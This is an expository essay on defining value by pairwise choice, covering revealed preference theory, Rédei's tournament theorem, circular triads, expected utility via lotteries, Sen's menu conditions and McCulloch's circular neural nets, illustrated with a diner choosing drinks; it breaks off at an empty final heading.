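# Defining value by choice between two options: what the definition does and does not commit one to

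## The definition and where it came from

According to the choice definition of value, a person values one thing above another if they take the first when offered a choice between the two. The definition is appealing because it defines valuation, which nobody can observe, in terms of choices, which anybody can. It belongs to a family of ideas that economists call revealed preference, and it is used in the theory of consumer demand, decision theory and moral philosophy. Developers of AI systems use a related idea when they train a system on records of which of two answers people picked.

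An agent values x above y if and only if the agent takes x when offered exactly x and y. The things on offer are *options*, and the options offered together form a *menu*. The definition concerns choices from menus of two options, called *pairwise choices*.

Suppose a waiter offers Ruth coffee or tea at breakfast and she takes the coffee. Under the definition, Ruth values a cup of coffee above a cup of tea that morning, at that table. Her brother might take the tea, and so might Ruth at ten in the evening, or at breakfast with a sore throat. The relation therefore has five places, for an agent, a time, a set of circumstances and two options. The shorthand "x ≻ y" shows only the options. The agent can also be a group, such as a committee, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry allows for collectives.

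The choice definition uses only choices between exactly two options. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, work with a *choice function*, a rule that assigns to every menu the one option that the agent takes from it. Coffee, tea and juice make seven menus: three with a single drink, three pairs and the full set. Rubinstein and Salant mention a person who takes a from a menu of a, b and c, but b from a menu of a and b. Suppose Ruth does the same, taking coffee when all three drinks are available and tea when the juice has run out. By the choice definition, she values tea above coffee, whatever she takes from the full set. Inferring what an agent would choose from a pair based on choices from larger menus requires a further assumption about how the agent's choices from different menus are related.

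On the choice definition, value is comparative, so Ruth's choice ranks coffee above tea without giving coffee an amount of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preference also compares one item with another, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one item at a time. Ruth may find both drinks vile and still take the coffee, and she may prefer it slightly or strongly. Scores of 2 for coffee and 1 for tea fit her choice, and so do 1,000 and 1, or −1 and −50, since each pair puts coffee higher. An assignment of numbers that respects the order in this way is a *utility function*, and at this stage the order is all the information it contains.

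The amount Ruth would pay to exchange tea for coffee only summarises more pairwise choices, such as the one between coffee with fifty pence less and tea with all her money. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used choices between gambles to derive numbers that do represent how far apart two options stand. In their work too, preference is basic and the numbers are derived from it.

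### Concepts and measuring procedures

An *operational definition* defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. The idea comes from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). For example, we find the length of a house by laying a rod along it end over end and counting. Bridgman argued that a detailed enough description of this procedure gives the full meaning of "length", because the concept "involves as much as and nothing more than the set of operations". He contrasted this with absolute time, which Isaac Newton described as flowing uniformly on its own. No clock or other procedure could determine the absolute time of an event, so Bridgman called the notion meaningless rather than false.

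Bridgman had met the difficulty in his own laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and that every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to devise new measures before he could know how high the pressures were.

Two of Bridgman's conclusions apply to value. The first is that different procedures give different concepts. A measuring rod cannot reach the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light, and Bridgman thought that, strictly, the result should have a separate name from length measured with a rod. By the same reasoning, offering Ruth two cups and asking her which drink she likes better are different procedures, so a strict operationalist would say they give two concepts that share the word "value". Bridgman did let procedures share a name for practical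 purposes, provided that they agree wherever an experimenter can carry out both. Whether offers and questions agree in this way is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle. The second conclusion is that a concept has no meaning where nobody can carry out the procedure. If no one could ever offer a person a certain pair of things, then on this view there is no fact about which of them the person values more.

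According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and psychologists now regard operationalism, as a general theory of meaning, as extreme and outmoded, and it is doubtful that Bridgman meant to propose a theory of meaning at all. One can reject that theory and still accept the choice definition, because defining one term by a procedure does not commit anyone to the view that all terms get their meaning that way.

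### From utility to choice

Economists had their own reasons for wanting such a definition. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and that the amount they expect from each option, its utility, influences their decision. They explained preference by utility, so Ruth prefers coffee because it gives her more utility. But nobody could measure utility, so Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should consider only how a person ranks things. John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on such rankings in 1934, though they still took the ranking to be something in the buyer's mind.

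Paul Samuelson wanted that gone as well. In 1938 he proposed to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". The older theory began with preferences and derived choices from them. *Revealed preference* turns this round, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains: choice comes first, and a preference ordering is a formal way of representing it. (The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch was soon to demand likewise that a science of value observe choice.)

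Samuelson's agent is a shopper who chooses among all the baskets of goods she can afford. Suppose Ruth has £12 a week for packets of coffee and tea. In the first week coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and she buys four of each for the full £12. She could have bought two of coffee and five of tea for £9, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. The next week coffee costs £1 and tea £2, and she buys two of coffee and five of tea, again for £12. But four of each would also have cost £12 that week. She has now passed over each basket in favour of the other, and no fixed ranking without ties can account for both purchases. Samuelson's central postulate, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules this out. It states that if Ruth buys x at prices p when y costs no more (p·y ≤ p·x), then at any prices q at which she buys the different basket y, x must cost more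 (q·x > q·y).

The postulate's advantage was that it refers only to prices and purchases, so a shopper's receipts can refute it. Samuelson also claimed, in another 1938 paper, quoted by Wong, that a theory built on this new base could include all the elements of the previous analysis.

The claim turned out to be too strong. The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so a shopper can satisfy it and still have circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. This cannot happen with only two goods, as *Transitivity of preferences* notes, but it can with more. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced what economists call the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length. He proved that a shopper who obeys it behaves exactly like one who maximises a utility function.

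That result is awkward for Samuelson's project if he meant to replace utility theory, because two theories with the same consequences for demand are hard to tell apart as rivals. It is a major success if he meant to work out what utility theory implies for observable behaviour, which is how he came to describe his aim. By 1948 he was writing that a buyer's market behaviour reveals a preference pattern, if there is a consistent one, which suggests that the preferences lie behind the behaviour. In his 1970 Nobel lecture he drew a comparison with physics, where describing a ball as rolling down a slope *as if* to minimise a certain quantity helps physicists formulate predictable regularities. He said his first papers on revealed preference had been about what a scientist gains by relating a description of behaviour to a maximising problem of this sort. Historians still argue over whether he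 had changed his mind, and Hands (2014) studied Samuelson's archives with that question in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*.

### Three claims under one name

Hands also says that revealed preference is a broad framework with several versions, and that people understand its variety poorly. Philosophers use the name for at least three different claims.

As a research programme, revealed preference runs from Samuelson and Houthakker to Sydney Afriat, who showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists in this tradition fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from new menus. Using this method does not require any particular view of what a preference is.

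A separate claim is that economists should use only people's choices as evidence of what they prefer, which excludes interviews, psychological experiments and brain scans. This claim needs its own argument, because the fact that choices are good evidence is no reason to ignore other evidence.

A separate claim, *behaviourism about preference*, is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in actual or possible choices. Its defenders usually apply it only to the word "preference" as economists use it in their work, so an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine may mean a state of her own mind without contradicting the view. The rival view, *mentalism*, is that a preference is a state of mind that helps to produce choices. If behaviourism is true, it makes sense to look only at choices, since preferences consist of nothing else. But looking only at choices does not commit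 one to behaviourism, just as a doctor with only a thermometer to go by would not conclude that a fever is a thermometer reading.

The choice definition only settles how a word is used, so by itself it amounts to none of these. Someone who adopts it agrees to say "Ruth values coffee above tea" exactly when Ruth takes the coffee, but may still believe in a state of Ruth's mind that deserves some other name. A behaviourist must also claim that there was never anything else for the word to pick out. That claim is about people, or about economics, so stipulating a definition cannot make it true.

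### Actual, hypothetical and stated choices

The phrase "takes x when offered" is ambiguous. It could mean that whenever somebody offers Ruth coffee and tea, she takes the coffee. But if nobody ever makes the offer, that statement is true because there are no counterexamples, and so is the statement that she always takes the tea. Ruth would then value each above the other, which is absurd. One remedy is to apply the definition only to pairs that somebody has in fact offered, and to say nothing about the rest. The other is to define value by what Ruth *would* take if offered both. Anyone who wants to say that Ruth has values even when nobody is offering her anything needs this second reading.

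An actual choice is an event that an observer can record. A hypothetical choice is the one an agent would make if offered the options. An observer has to infer it, usually from actual choices in similar circumstances, and may get it wrong. A *stated preference* is an answer to a question. When Ruth answers "tea", she chooses what to say, but she doesn't commit herself to drinking tea.

Some preferences seem to concern options the agent will never have to choose between. Rubinstein and Salant mention a liking for one season over another, and a person's views on what to do if he became emperor of Rome. They also give a more telling case from game theory, which can be illustrated with two cafés. Ruth and a friend must each walk to one of the cafés, and they cannot agree beforehand on which. Both would most like to meet at the first café, next to meet at the second, and least of all to miss each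 other. Wherever the friend goes, Ruth can only choose between meeting him there and missing him. She never chooses between the two meetings, because she does not control where he goes. Yet we need that comparison to say that meeting at the second café is worse for both of them than meeting at the first. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists who want to judge outcomes cannot do without mental preferences.

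A defender of the choice definition can answer that Ruth would have taken the first meeting if a third party had offered her a choice between the two. This is a fair answer, but the definition was appealing because choices can be observed, and this one can't be, since nobody made her the offer.

### Coffee, tea and juice

If the waiter offers Ruth all three pairs, one after another, she takes coffee over tea, tea over juice, and coffee over juice. Her choices are *transitive*, meaning that if x stands above y and y above z, then x stands above z. They are also *complete*, meaning that for any two drinks, either one stands above the other or they are tied. The bare definition cannot represent a tie, though, because it has her always take one drink or the other. An order with both properties is a *ranking*, and hers is coffee, tea, juice.

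Completeness, the requirement that a person rank any two options, is easier to meet with forced choices than with the preferences she already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who knows which of five things she likes best need not rank the other four. Ruth, who always has coffee, may not have made up her mind between tea and juice. If a waiter makes her choose, she will take one of them, and on the definition she then values it above the other.

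The definition does not guarantee transitivity. Within a single offer, Ruth cannot choose both coffee over tea and tea over coffee, but the three pairs are separate offers, and nothing in the definition connects them. Each pair has two possible results, so there are eight possible patterns. Six are rankings, and the other two are circular, such as coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee. The offers also come at different times, and time is one of the five places in the relation. To read a single ranking off Ruth's choices, an observer has to assume that her values stayed the same from one offer to the next.

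The definition raises four questions. The first is when pairwise choices add up to a ranking, and what to say about Ruth if her choices go in a circle or if she does not care which cup she gets. The second is how an observer should decide what she chose, since the cup she took was the coffee, but it was also the hotter cup and the one nearer her hand. The third is whether valuing something can explain choosing it. People ordinarily say that Ruth took the coffee because she valued it, but if valuing it consists in taking it, that explanation looks empty. The fourth is whether what Ruth values is good for her, since she may take the coffee every morning and be the worse for it.

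## How pairwise choices yield a ranking

Suppose the waiter now has five drinks (coffee, tea, juice, water and milk) and offers Ruth every pair of them. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five drinks make ten. Ruth must take one drink from each pair, so there are no ties. Mathematicians call such a record a *tournament*, because it looks like the results of a competition in which everybody plays everybody else once and no game ends in a draw. Erdős and Moon note in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament* that a tournament can equally represent the outcome of a paired-comparison experiment.

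### A list that always exists

Whatever Ruth chooses, you can list the drinks so that she took each one over the one directly below it. This follows from a theorem that László Rédei published in 1934. To prove it, you can start with any two drinks, put the one she took on top, and then add the others one at a time. Each new drink goes directly above the highest drink on the list that Ruth passed over in favour of the new one, or at the bottom if there is none. If there is a drink directly above the new one, Ruth took it over the new one, since otherwise the new one would have gone higher.

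Suppose Ruth makes these ten choices:

| Drink | Ruth took it over | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | milk, tea, water, juice | 4 |
| Milk | tea, water, juice | 3 |
| Tea | water, juice | 2 |
| Water | juice | 1 |
| Juice | none | 0 |

The list starts with coffee above tea. Juice goes at the bottom, because she took both of the others over it. Water goes between tea and juice. Milk goes between coffee and tea, because she took coffee over milk and milk over tea. Those two choices are enough to place milk, without checking her choices between milk and water or juice. The list is now coffee, milk, tea, water, juice.

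The list guarantees only the order of neighbours, which is also its weakness. Suppose Ruth had chosen juice over milk and made the same choices as before in the other nine pairs. The same list would still meet Rédei's condition, because juice and milk are not neighbours on it. But it puts milk second and juice last, so it would wrongly suggest that she chose milk over juice.

With that one change, her choices contain two *circular triads*, groups of three options in which she takes the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. One consists of milk, tea and juice, the other of milk, water and juice. The list is a ranking only if there are no such triads. Suppose Ruth takes x over y and y over z. Between x and z, she takes either z, which completes a circular triad, or x, as transitivity requires. So if there are no circular triads, her choices are transitive,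 and she takes each drink on the list over every drink below it.

Counting wins is a quick way to check whether the choices form a ranking. In a ranking of n options, the top one has n−1 wins, the next has n−2, and so on down to 0. Conversely, if the counts follow this pattern, the choices form a ranking. Ruth took the option with n−1 wins over everything else. The option with n−2 wins lost only to that one, so she took it over all the rest, and the same reasoning continues down the list. The table above passes the check. In the altered version, the counts are 4 for coffee, 2 each for milk and tea, and 1 each for water and juice, so the choices must go in a circle somewhere.

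In 1934 Rédei proved that a list always exists and that the number of possible lists is always odd. Schweser, Stiebitz and Toft (2025), in *The Tournament Theorem of Rédei revisited*, derive the second result from a stronger theorem in the same 1934 paper. If we reverse one choice in any pattern, say from u over v to v over u, the lists in which u and v are not neighbours stay valid. Lists with u directly above v drop out, and lists with v directly above u come in. The stronger theorem implies that these two numbers are both even or both odd, so the total changes by an even number. A ranking has exactly one list. Since we can reach any pattern from a ranking by reversing choices one at a time, the total is odd for every pattern.

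In Ruth's altered choices there are five lists. Coffee heads them all, and below it come:

- milk, tea, water, juice
- tea, water, juice, milk
- tea, juice, milk, water
- water, juice, milk, tea
- juice, milk, tea, water

The order in which one adds the drinks determines which of these rankings the insertion method produces. Someone who built only one list could, with equal justification, report juice as Ruth's second favourite or her least favourite.

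### What a coin-flipper would do

The choice definition does not guarantee a ranking, so when a person's choices do form a ranking, we learn something about that person. How much we learn depends on the number of options, n. Someone who settles every pair by flipping a fair coin is equally likely to produce any of 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of choices. Of these patterns, n! are rankings, one for each possible order of the options, so the probability of getting a ranking is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2).

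| Options | Pairs | Patterns | Rankings | Chance of a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

Choosing between each pair of three drinks by coin flip would produce a consistent ranking three times out of four, so such a ranking is hardly evidence of anything. Coin flips would rarely produce a consistent ranking of seven drinks, so a ranking that long is strong evidence that something other than chance determined the choices.

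The choices that yield a ranking need not come from liking one drink more than another. A person who always takes the drink whose name comes first in the alphabet produces a perfect ranking of any number of drinks. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. Economists would call these choices "rational" because they all fit a single ordering of the options. Border thinks the word is unfortunate, since most people would call the behaviour irrational.

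The test also misses some mistakes. Suppose Ruth has a ranking but picks up the wrong cup once. If the two drinks are neighbours in her ranking, her choices still form a perfect ranking, with those two swapped, and no observer could tell that she had made a mistake. If they are further apart, her mistake creates at least one circular triad. With five drinks, four of the ten pairs are neighbours, and mistakes are presumably most likely on those pairs, if she cares least about the difference between them.

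### Asking fewer questions

The waiter can find Ruth's ranking of five drinks with seven offers instead of ten if he assumes that her choices are transitive. He first offers her coffee or tea, and she takes coffee. He then offers milk or water, and she takes milk. Finally, he offers coffee or milk, and she takes coffee. He now knows that she ranks coffee above milk, milk above water, and coffee above tea.

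He then places juice in the order coffee, milk, water, starting with a choice between juice and milk, the middle drink. She takes the milk, so he tries water, and she takes that over juice too. The order is now coffee, milk, water, juice. Only tea is left, and he already knows it belongs below coffee, so he offers it against water, the middle of the remaining three. She takes the tea. When he offers tea and milk, she takes the milk, which gives him the full ranking of coffee, milk, tea, water, juice.

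No method can guarantee a ranking of five options with six offers, because six choices between two things can come out in only 64 ways and there are 120 possible rankings. The saving over offering every pair grows quickly with the number of options. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, but 573 offers are enough if one inserts the options into a ranked list one at a time, always comparing the new option with the middle one in the part of the list where it could still belong.

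The waiter never offered coffee with water, coffee with juice, or tea with juice. He inferred those three results by transitivity, so if Ruth's choices are not transitive, his ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose that in his fourth offer she takes juice over milk, as in the altered version. He then offers juice against coffee, and she takes coffee. The order so far is coffee, juice, milk, water. He places tea by offering it against milk and then water, and announces that she ranks the drinks coffee, juice, milk, tea, water. But she would take either tea or water over juice, and he never offered her those pairs. Because he asks only questions whose answers he cannot already infer, no answer can contradict the earlier ones. Sorting is therefore a good way to find a ranking that we already have reason to believe exists, but it cannot test whether one exists.

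### What the numbers mean

It is easy to find a utility function for a ranking of finitely many options. We can use the win counts, which give coffee 4, milk 3, tea 2, water 1 and juice 0. As with two drinks, only the order of the numbers means anything, so for three options the scores 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 carry the same information. Economists call such numbers *ordinal utility*.

Win counts rank the drinks but don't measure how much more Ruth values one than another. The gap between two drinks' counts reflects how many other drinks rank between them. Coffee is two wins ahead of tea, but if we took milk off the list, it would be only one win ahead, though Ruth's attitude to coffee and tea would be the same.

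With infinitely many options, a ranking can be complete and transitive even though no utility function represents it. Suppose a drinker ranks cups of coffee by strength and breaks ties in favor of the hotter cup. A utility function would have to give a hotter cup a higher number than a cooler one of the same strength, so each strength would take up its own stretch of the number line, and these stretches could not overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But strength varies continuously, so there are more strengths than fractions, and no such function can exist. Border gives this argument in terms of points on a plane.

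### Measuring strength with lotteries

Finding out how far apart two options stand requires further choices, and the usual method is to offer gambles. Suppose Ruth ranks three of the drinks in the order coffee, tea, juice. The waiter offers her either a cup of tea or a ticket that gives her coffee with probability p and juice otherwise. This is still a pairwise choice, though one option is a lottery. She takes the ticket if p is 100%, since it guarantees coffee, and the tea if p is zero, since the ticket would only get her juice. By trying different values of p, the waiter finds that she chooses the tea below 70% and the ticket above it, so the two are tied at 70%.

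We can give juice the number 0 and coffee the number 1. The ticket's *expected utility* is the average of the numbers for its prizes, weighted by their probabilities: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Tea is tied with the ticket, so tea also gets 0.7.

This procedure can distinguish between sets of scores that give the same ranking. Ruth would have switched at 50% if the right scores for coffee, tea and juice were 3, 2 and 1, but at about 1% if they were 100, 2 and 1.

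The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, like the freezing point and boiling point that fix the Celsius scale. We can multiply all the numbers by the same positive amount, or add the same amount to each. These changes preserve the ratios between differences, so the step from juice to tea is 7/3 as large as the step from tea to coffee on every permitted scale. But it makes no sense to say that tea is 70% as good as coffee, because moving the zero changes that figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an *interval scale*, and contrasts it with a *ratio scale* such as length, on which 12 metres is twice 6 metres.

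A single changeover point does not establish that Ruth has a utility function of this kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that she has one if her choices among lotteries are complete and transitive, as any ranking requires, and also meet two new conditions:

- *Continuity*: if she ranks L above M and M above N, then there is some probability, neither 0 nor 1, at which a gamble between L and N is tied with M.
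- *Independence*: if she ranks L above M, then she also ranks a given chance of L, with N otherwise, above the same chance of M, with N otherwise. This holds whatever N is.

The theory also assumes that Ruth cares only about the final probabilities, so she values a ticket whose prize is another ticket the same as a single ticket with the same overall chances. Under these assumptions, she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

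Continuity requires that a person who prefers a pound to a penny and a penny to death would accept some small enough risk of death to get the pound instead of the penny.

Independence is the condition people most famously violate. In a common version of a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a million pounds for certain to a ticket with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice in both. People who choose this way have no utility function of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind.

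Even if Ruth meets all the conditions, 0.7 may not measure how much she likes tea. She may find tea exactly halfway between juice and coffee, and demand a 70% chance of coffee because she dislikes gambling. We can't tell from her choices among lotteries whether the number reflects her liking for tea or her dislike of risk. It accurately summarises how she trades tea against the risk of getting juice, but the claim that it measures strength of feeling needs a separate argument.

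### Choices from larger menus

If Ruth takes coffee over tea and coffee over juice, the choice definition does not imply that she will take coffee when she sees all three, though it seems obvious that she will. Rubinstein and Salant's example of the person who takes a from three options and b from two of them shows this. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worked out what one has to add to the definition to draw that conclusion.

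Sen's conditions allow for ties. Ruth may be equally happy with coffee or tea, rule out only the juice, and let the waiter decide. Let us say that she *accepts* an option from a menu if she does not rule it out. The two conditions are then:

- *α (contraction)*: if she accepts x from a menu, she also accepts x from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- *γ (expansion)*: if she accepts x from each of two menus, she also accepts x from the menu that combines them.

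Condition α is the older of the two. Border notes that John Nash used it in his theory of bargaining, under the name "Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives", and that Herman Chernoff proposed it for statistical decisions.

Together, α and γ let pairwise choices determine the choices from larger menus. If Ruth accepts coffee from a menu of coffee, tea and juice, then by α she accepts it from every pair on that menu that contains it. Conversely, if she accepts coffee from the pair with tea and from the pair with juice, then by γ she accepts it from all three. So she accepts an option from a menu exactly when she accepts it from each pair it forms with another option on the menu. Sen's 1971 result, which *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) cites, is that α and γ hold exactly when a relation between pairs of options explains the choices from all menus in this way.

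That relation need not be a ranking. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, describes a traveller who chooses Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. Offered all three, the traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea. These choices satisfy α and γ, and the pairwise choices explain the choice from the full menu. But a ranking that tied Brussels with Korea and Korea with Amsterdam would also have to tie Brussels with Amsterdam, and the traveller prefers Amsterdam.

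This traveller's choices violate the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. The version for shoppers involved prices, but the general version needs only menus. Under the general version, if Ruth accepts x from some menu that contains y, then whenever she accepts y from a menu that contains x, she also accepts x. The traveller accepts Brussels when the only alternative is Korea, but accepts Korea and not Brussels when Amsterdam is also on the menu. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that if we consider every finite menu, the weak axiom holds exactly when a single ranking explains all the choices. In Border's statement of the result, menus of two and three options are enough.

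The menus of three are essential. Suppose we offer Ruth only pairs of drinks, and she always takes exactly one. Each pair appears on only one menu, so there is no second menu on which she could contradict herself. She satisfies the weak axiom even if she takes coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee. If we add the menu of all three drinks, her choices violate α, because whichever drink she takes, she turned it down in one of the pairs. Samuelson's shopper could likewise obey the weak axiom and still choose in a circle, because no set of prices gives a shopper a menu of exactly three baskets.

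Even a perfect ranking of pairs does not guarantee sensible choices from larger menus. Schenone also imagines a shopper who, offered fruits two at a time, takes apples over bananas, kiwis or dates, takes bananas or kiwis over dates, and accepts either bananas or kiwis when offered those two. These choices rank apples first, bananas and kiwis tied for second, and dates last. But when all four fruits are on sale, the shopper accepts apples or dates. Schenone separates the weak axiom into two conditions. The shopper meets the first, which makes the pairwise choices a ranking, but fails the second, which makes choices from larger menus follow from the pairwise ones.

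### When a third option changes the choice

People can violate α for ordinary reasons. Schenone repeats a story from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner who takes chicken when the only other dish is steak tartare. When the restaurant also has frog legs, which the diner doesn't want, the diner takes the steak tartare, because seeing frog legs on the menu suggests that the kitchen can be trusted with raw beef.

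Manners can have the same effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest, Erna, would like an apple but takes nothing when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl. If there were an orange as well, she would take the apple. Neither person seems confused. One might answer that the last apple is a different option from an apple with an orange beside it. This would preserve α but make options harder to identify.

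Some people violate α because of how they simplify a decision. Rubinstein and Salant consider a traveller who first crosses out any hotel that has fewer stars and costs more than another on the list, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose hotel B has more stars and costs less than hotel C, and the traveller's rule favours A over B and C over A. When all three are available, the traveller crosses out C because B is on the list, then takes A. When only A and C are available, C stays on the list and the traveller takes it. An observer who knew the procedure could work out its parts from these choices, but one who assumed that the traveller always takes the better option would conclude that A is both better and worse than C.

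Psychologists have produced a similar effect in experiments. In one reported by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in 1992, 106 people chose between six dollars and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose a plainly less attractive pen. Only 2% did, but 46% took the Cross pen. This is the *attraction effect*, in which adding an option clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. If everyone had a fixed ranking and took the highest option available, some people might have switched to the second pen, but adding it could not have moved anyone from the cash to the Cross pen.

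The two groups consisted of different people, so the experiment did not show anyone changing their mind. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. But Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had already found the effect in 1982 with several kinds of product, including cars and beer. Later work suggests that the effect is less general than it first seemed. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appeared when they described products by numerical ratings, but rarely when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room.

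A menu of two cannot include a decoy, which is a reason to prefer pairs when we want to know how someone compares two things. But shops and restaurants seldom offer exactly two options. Ruth's pairwise ranking predicts well what she will order from a full menu only if her choices also satisfy α and γ, and we have to check that by offering her larger menus.

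## Circular choices, ties and incomparable options

Suppose that every morning Ruth takes coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. By the choice definition, she values coffee above tea, tea above juice, and juice above coffee. These statements are consistent because each is about a different offer, but they don't form a ranking. A utility function would have to give coffee a higher number than tea, tea a higher one than juice, and juice a higher one than coffee, so coffee's number would have to be higher than itself.

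We can therefore say which of any two drinks Ruth values more, but not which of the three she values most. If the waiter offers her two drinks, and then offers the one she chose against the third, her final choice depends on which two he offered first.

| First offer | She takes | Second offer | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea | Coffee | Coffee or juice | Juice |
| Tea or juice | Tea | Tea or coffee | Coffee |
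| Juice or coffee | Juice | Juice or tea | Tea |

Ruth always ends up with the drink the waiter leaves out of the first offer, so if he wants to use up the juice, he can hold it back until the second. If Ruth had a ranking, she would end up with her top drink whatever the order.

A group's choices can also be circular. McCulloch (1956), in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, imagines three people in a democracy, each of whom prefers himself to the neighbour on his right, and that neighbour to the one on his left. When only two of them stand for election, each votes for himself, and the third person decides the result by voting for the neighbour on his right. Each of the three would therefore beat one rival and lose to the other, so whoever chooses the two candidates also determines the winner.

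An observer might try to remove a circle by describing the options in more detail, so that juice offered with coffee counts as a different option from juice offered with tea. Without this change, the circle remains, and any set of scores for the drinks will conflict with at least one of Ruth's three choices.

### Counting circular triads

With more than three options, choices can be partly circular. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed how to count the circular triads from the win counts alone. In any group of three options that is not circular, exactly one option wins against both of the others. An option with w wins does this in w(w−1)/2 groups, one for each pair of options that lost to it. Adding these numbers up gives the number of groups that are not circular, and the rest must be circular:

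d = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ w(w−1)/2

Suppose Ruth's choices among five drinks give win counts of 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0. Five drinks make ten groups of three. The drink with four wins beats both others in six of these groups, and each drink with two wins does so in one, which accounts for nine. The remaining group, made up of the three drinks with two wins each, is a circular triad. Ruth still has a clear favourite and a clear last choice, but her choices don't rank the three drinks in between.

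Kendall and Babington Smith used the number of circular triads to define a *coefficient of consistence*, which is 1 for a ranking and 0 when there are as many circular triads as possible. The largest possible number is (n³−n)/24 when n is odd and (n³−4n)/24 when n is even. For five options it is 5, so Ruth's one circular triad gives her a coefficient of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

That score is less high than it sounds. With five options, someone who flips a coin for every pair would score 0.5 on average, because each group of three has a one-in-four chance of being circular, and would score 0.8 or better 23% of the time.

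The coefficient is also a poor measure of how far someone is from having a ranking. Reversing a single choice in a ranking of five drinks can create between zero and three circular triads, depending on how far apart the two drinks are in the ranking. The range grows with more options. *Transitivity of preferences* gives the example of someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. There is one circular triad if the exception is preferring 0 to 2, but a hundred if it is preferring 0 to 101.

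### A net of six neurons

In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), McCulloch argued that circular choices could come from a nervous system in perfect working order, and not only from carelessness.

McCulloch started from the requirement that a scientific theory of value rest on observed choices, and asked what wiring an animal needs to make a choice. To pursue an end, an animal needs a closed loop, in which nerve signals lead to an action and the effects of the action come back as new signals. To choose between two ends that it cannot pursue together, it needs two loops and a connection through which activity in one suppresses the other. For three ends, there are two possible arrangements. In the first, loop A suppresses B and C, and B suppresses C. We can draw this on flat paper without any connections crossing, and he showed that the same is true for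 any number of ends in a strict order. In the second, A suppresses B, B suppresses C, and C suppresses A. Drawing this takes one crossing on flat paper, but none on the surface of a doughnut.

The second net needs only six neurons. It always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so anyone who knows the wiring can predict its choices. McCulloch called such an arrangement a *heterarchy*, as opposed to a hierarchy. He said that experimenters in aesthetics, economics and animal conditioning had found circular preferences under constant conditions, and that a single case was enough to refute the idea that values are amounts of one kind of thing. He concluded that "for values, there can be no common scale".

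The wiring argument shows that a circle is possible without error, changes of mind or a complicated brain. The conclusion about values in general does not follow, because a circle among three options shows only that no set of numbers fits that agent's choices among those three. The agent may still rank everything else, and another agent may rank those three. McCulloch later wrote that he saw no reason to expect either kind of wiring to have more survival value than the other, so he had no reason to think that all animals, or all parts of one animal, have the circular kind.

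The inference also assumes that an agent's choices always follow its values. Someone who regards valuing as a state of mind can say that Ruth likes each drink to a definite degree, but that something else, such as the position of the cups, sometimes decides which one she takes. A supporter of the choice definition has to reject this reply, because under that definition Ruth's choices can't conflict with her values.

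The examples also provide little evidence. In his later paper, McCulloch says that his own choices were circular when he compared three rectangles, divided into two, three and five equal parts. He also says that "say, a hundred male rats", deprived of food and sex, will all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. He names no study and gives no figures for the rats.

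### Experiments with people

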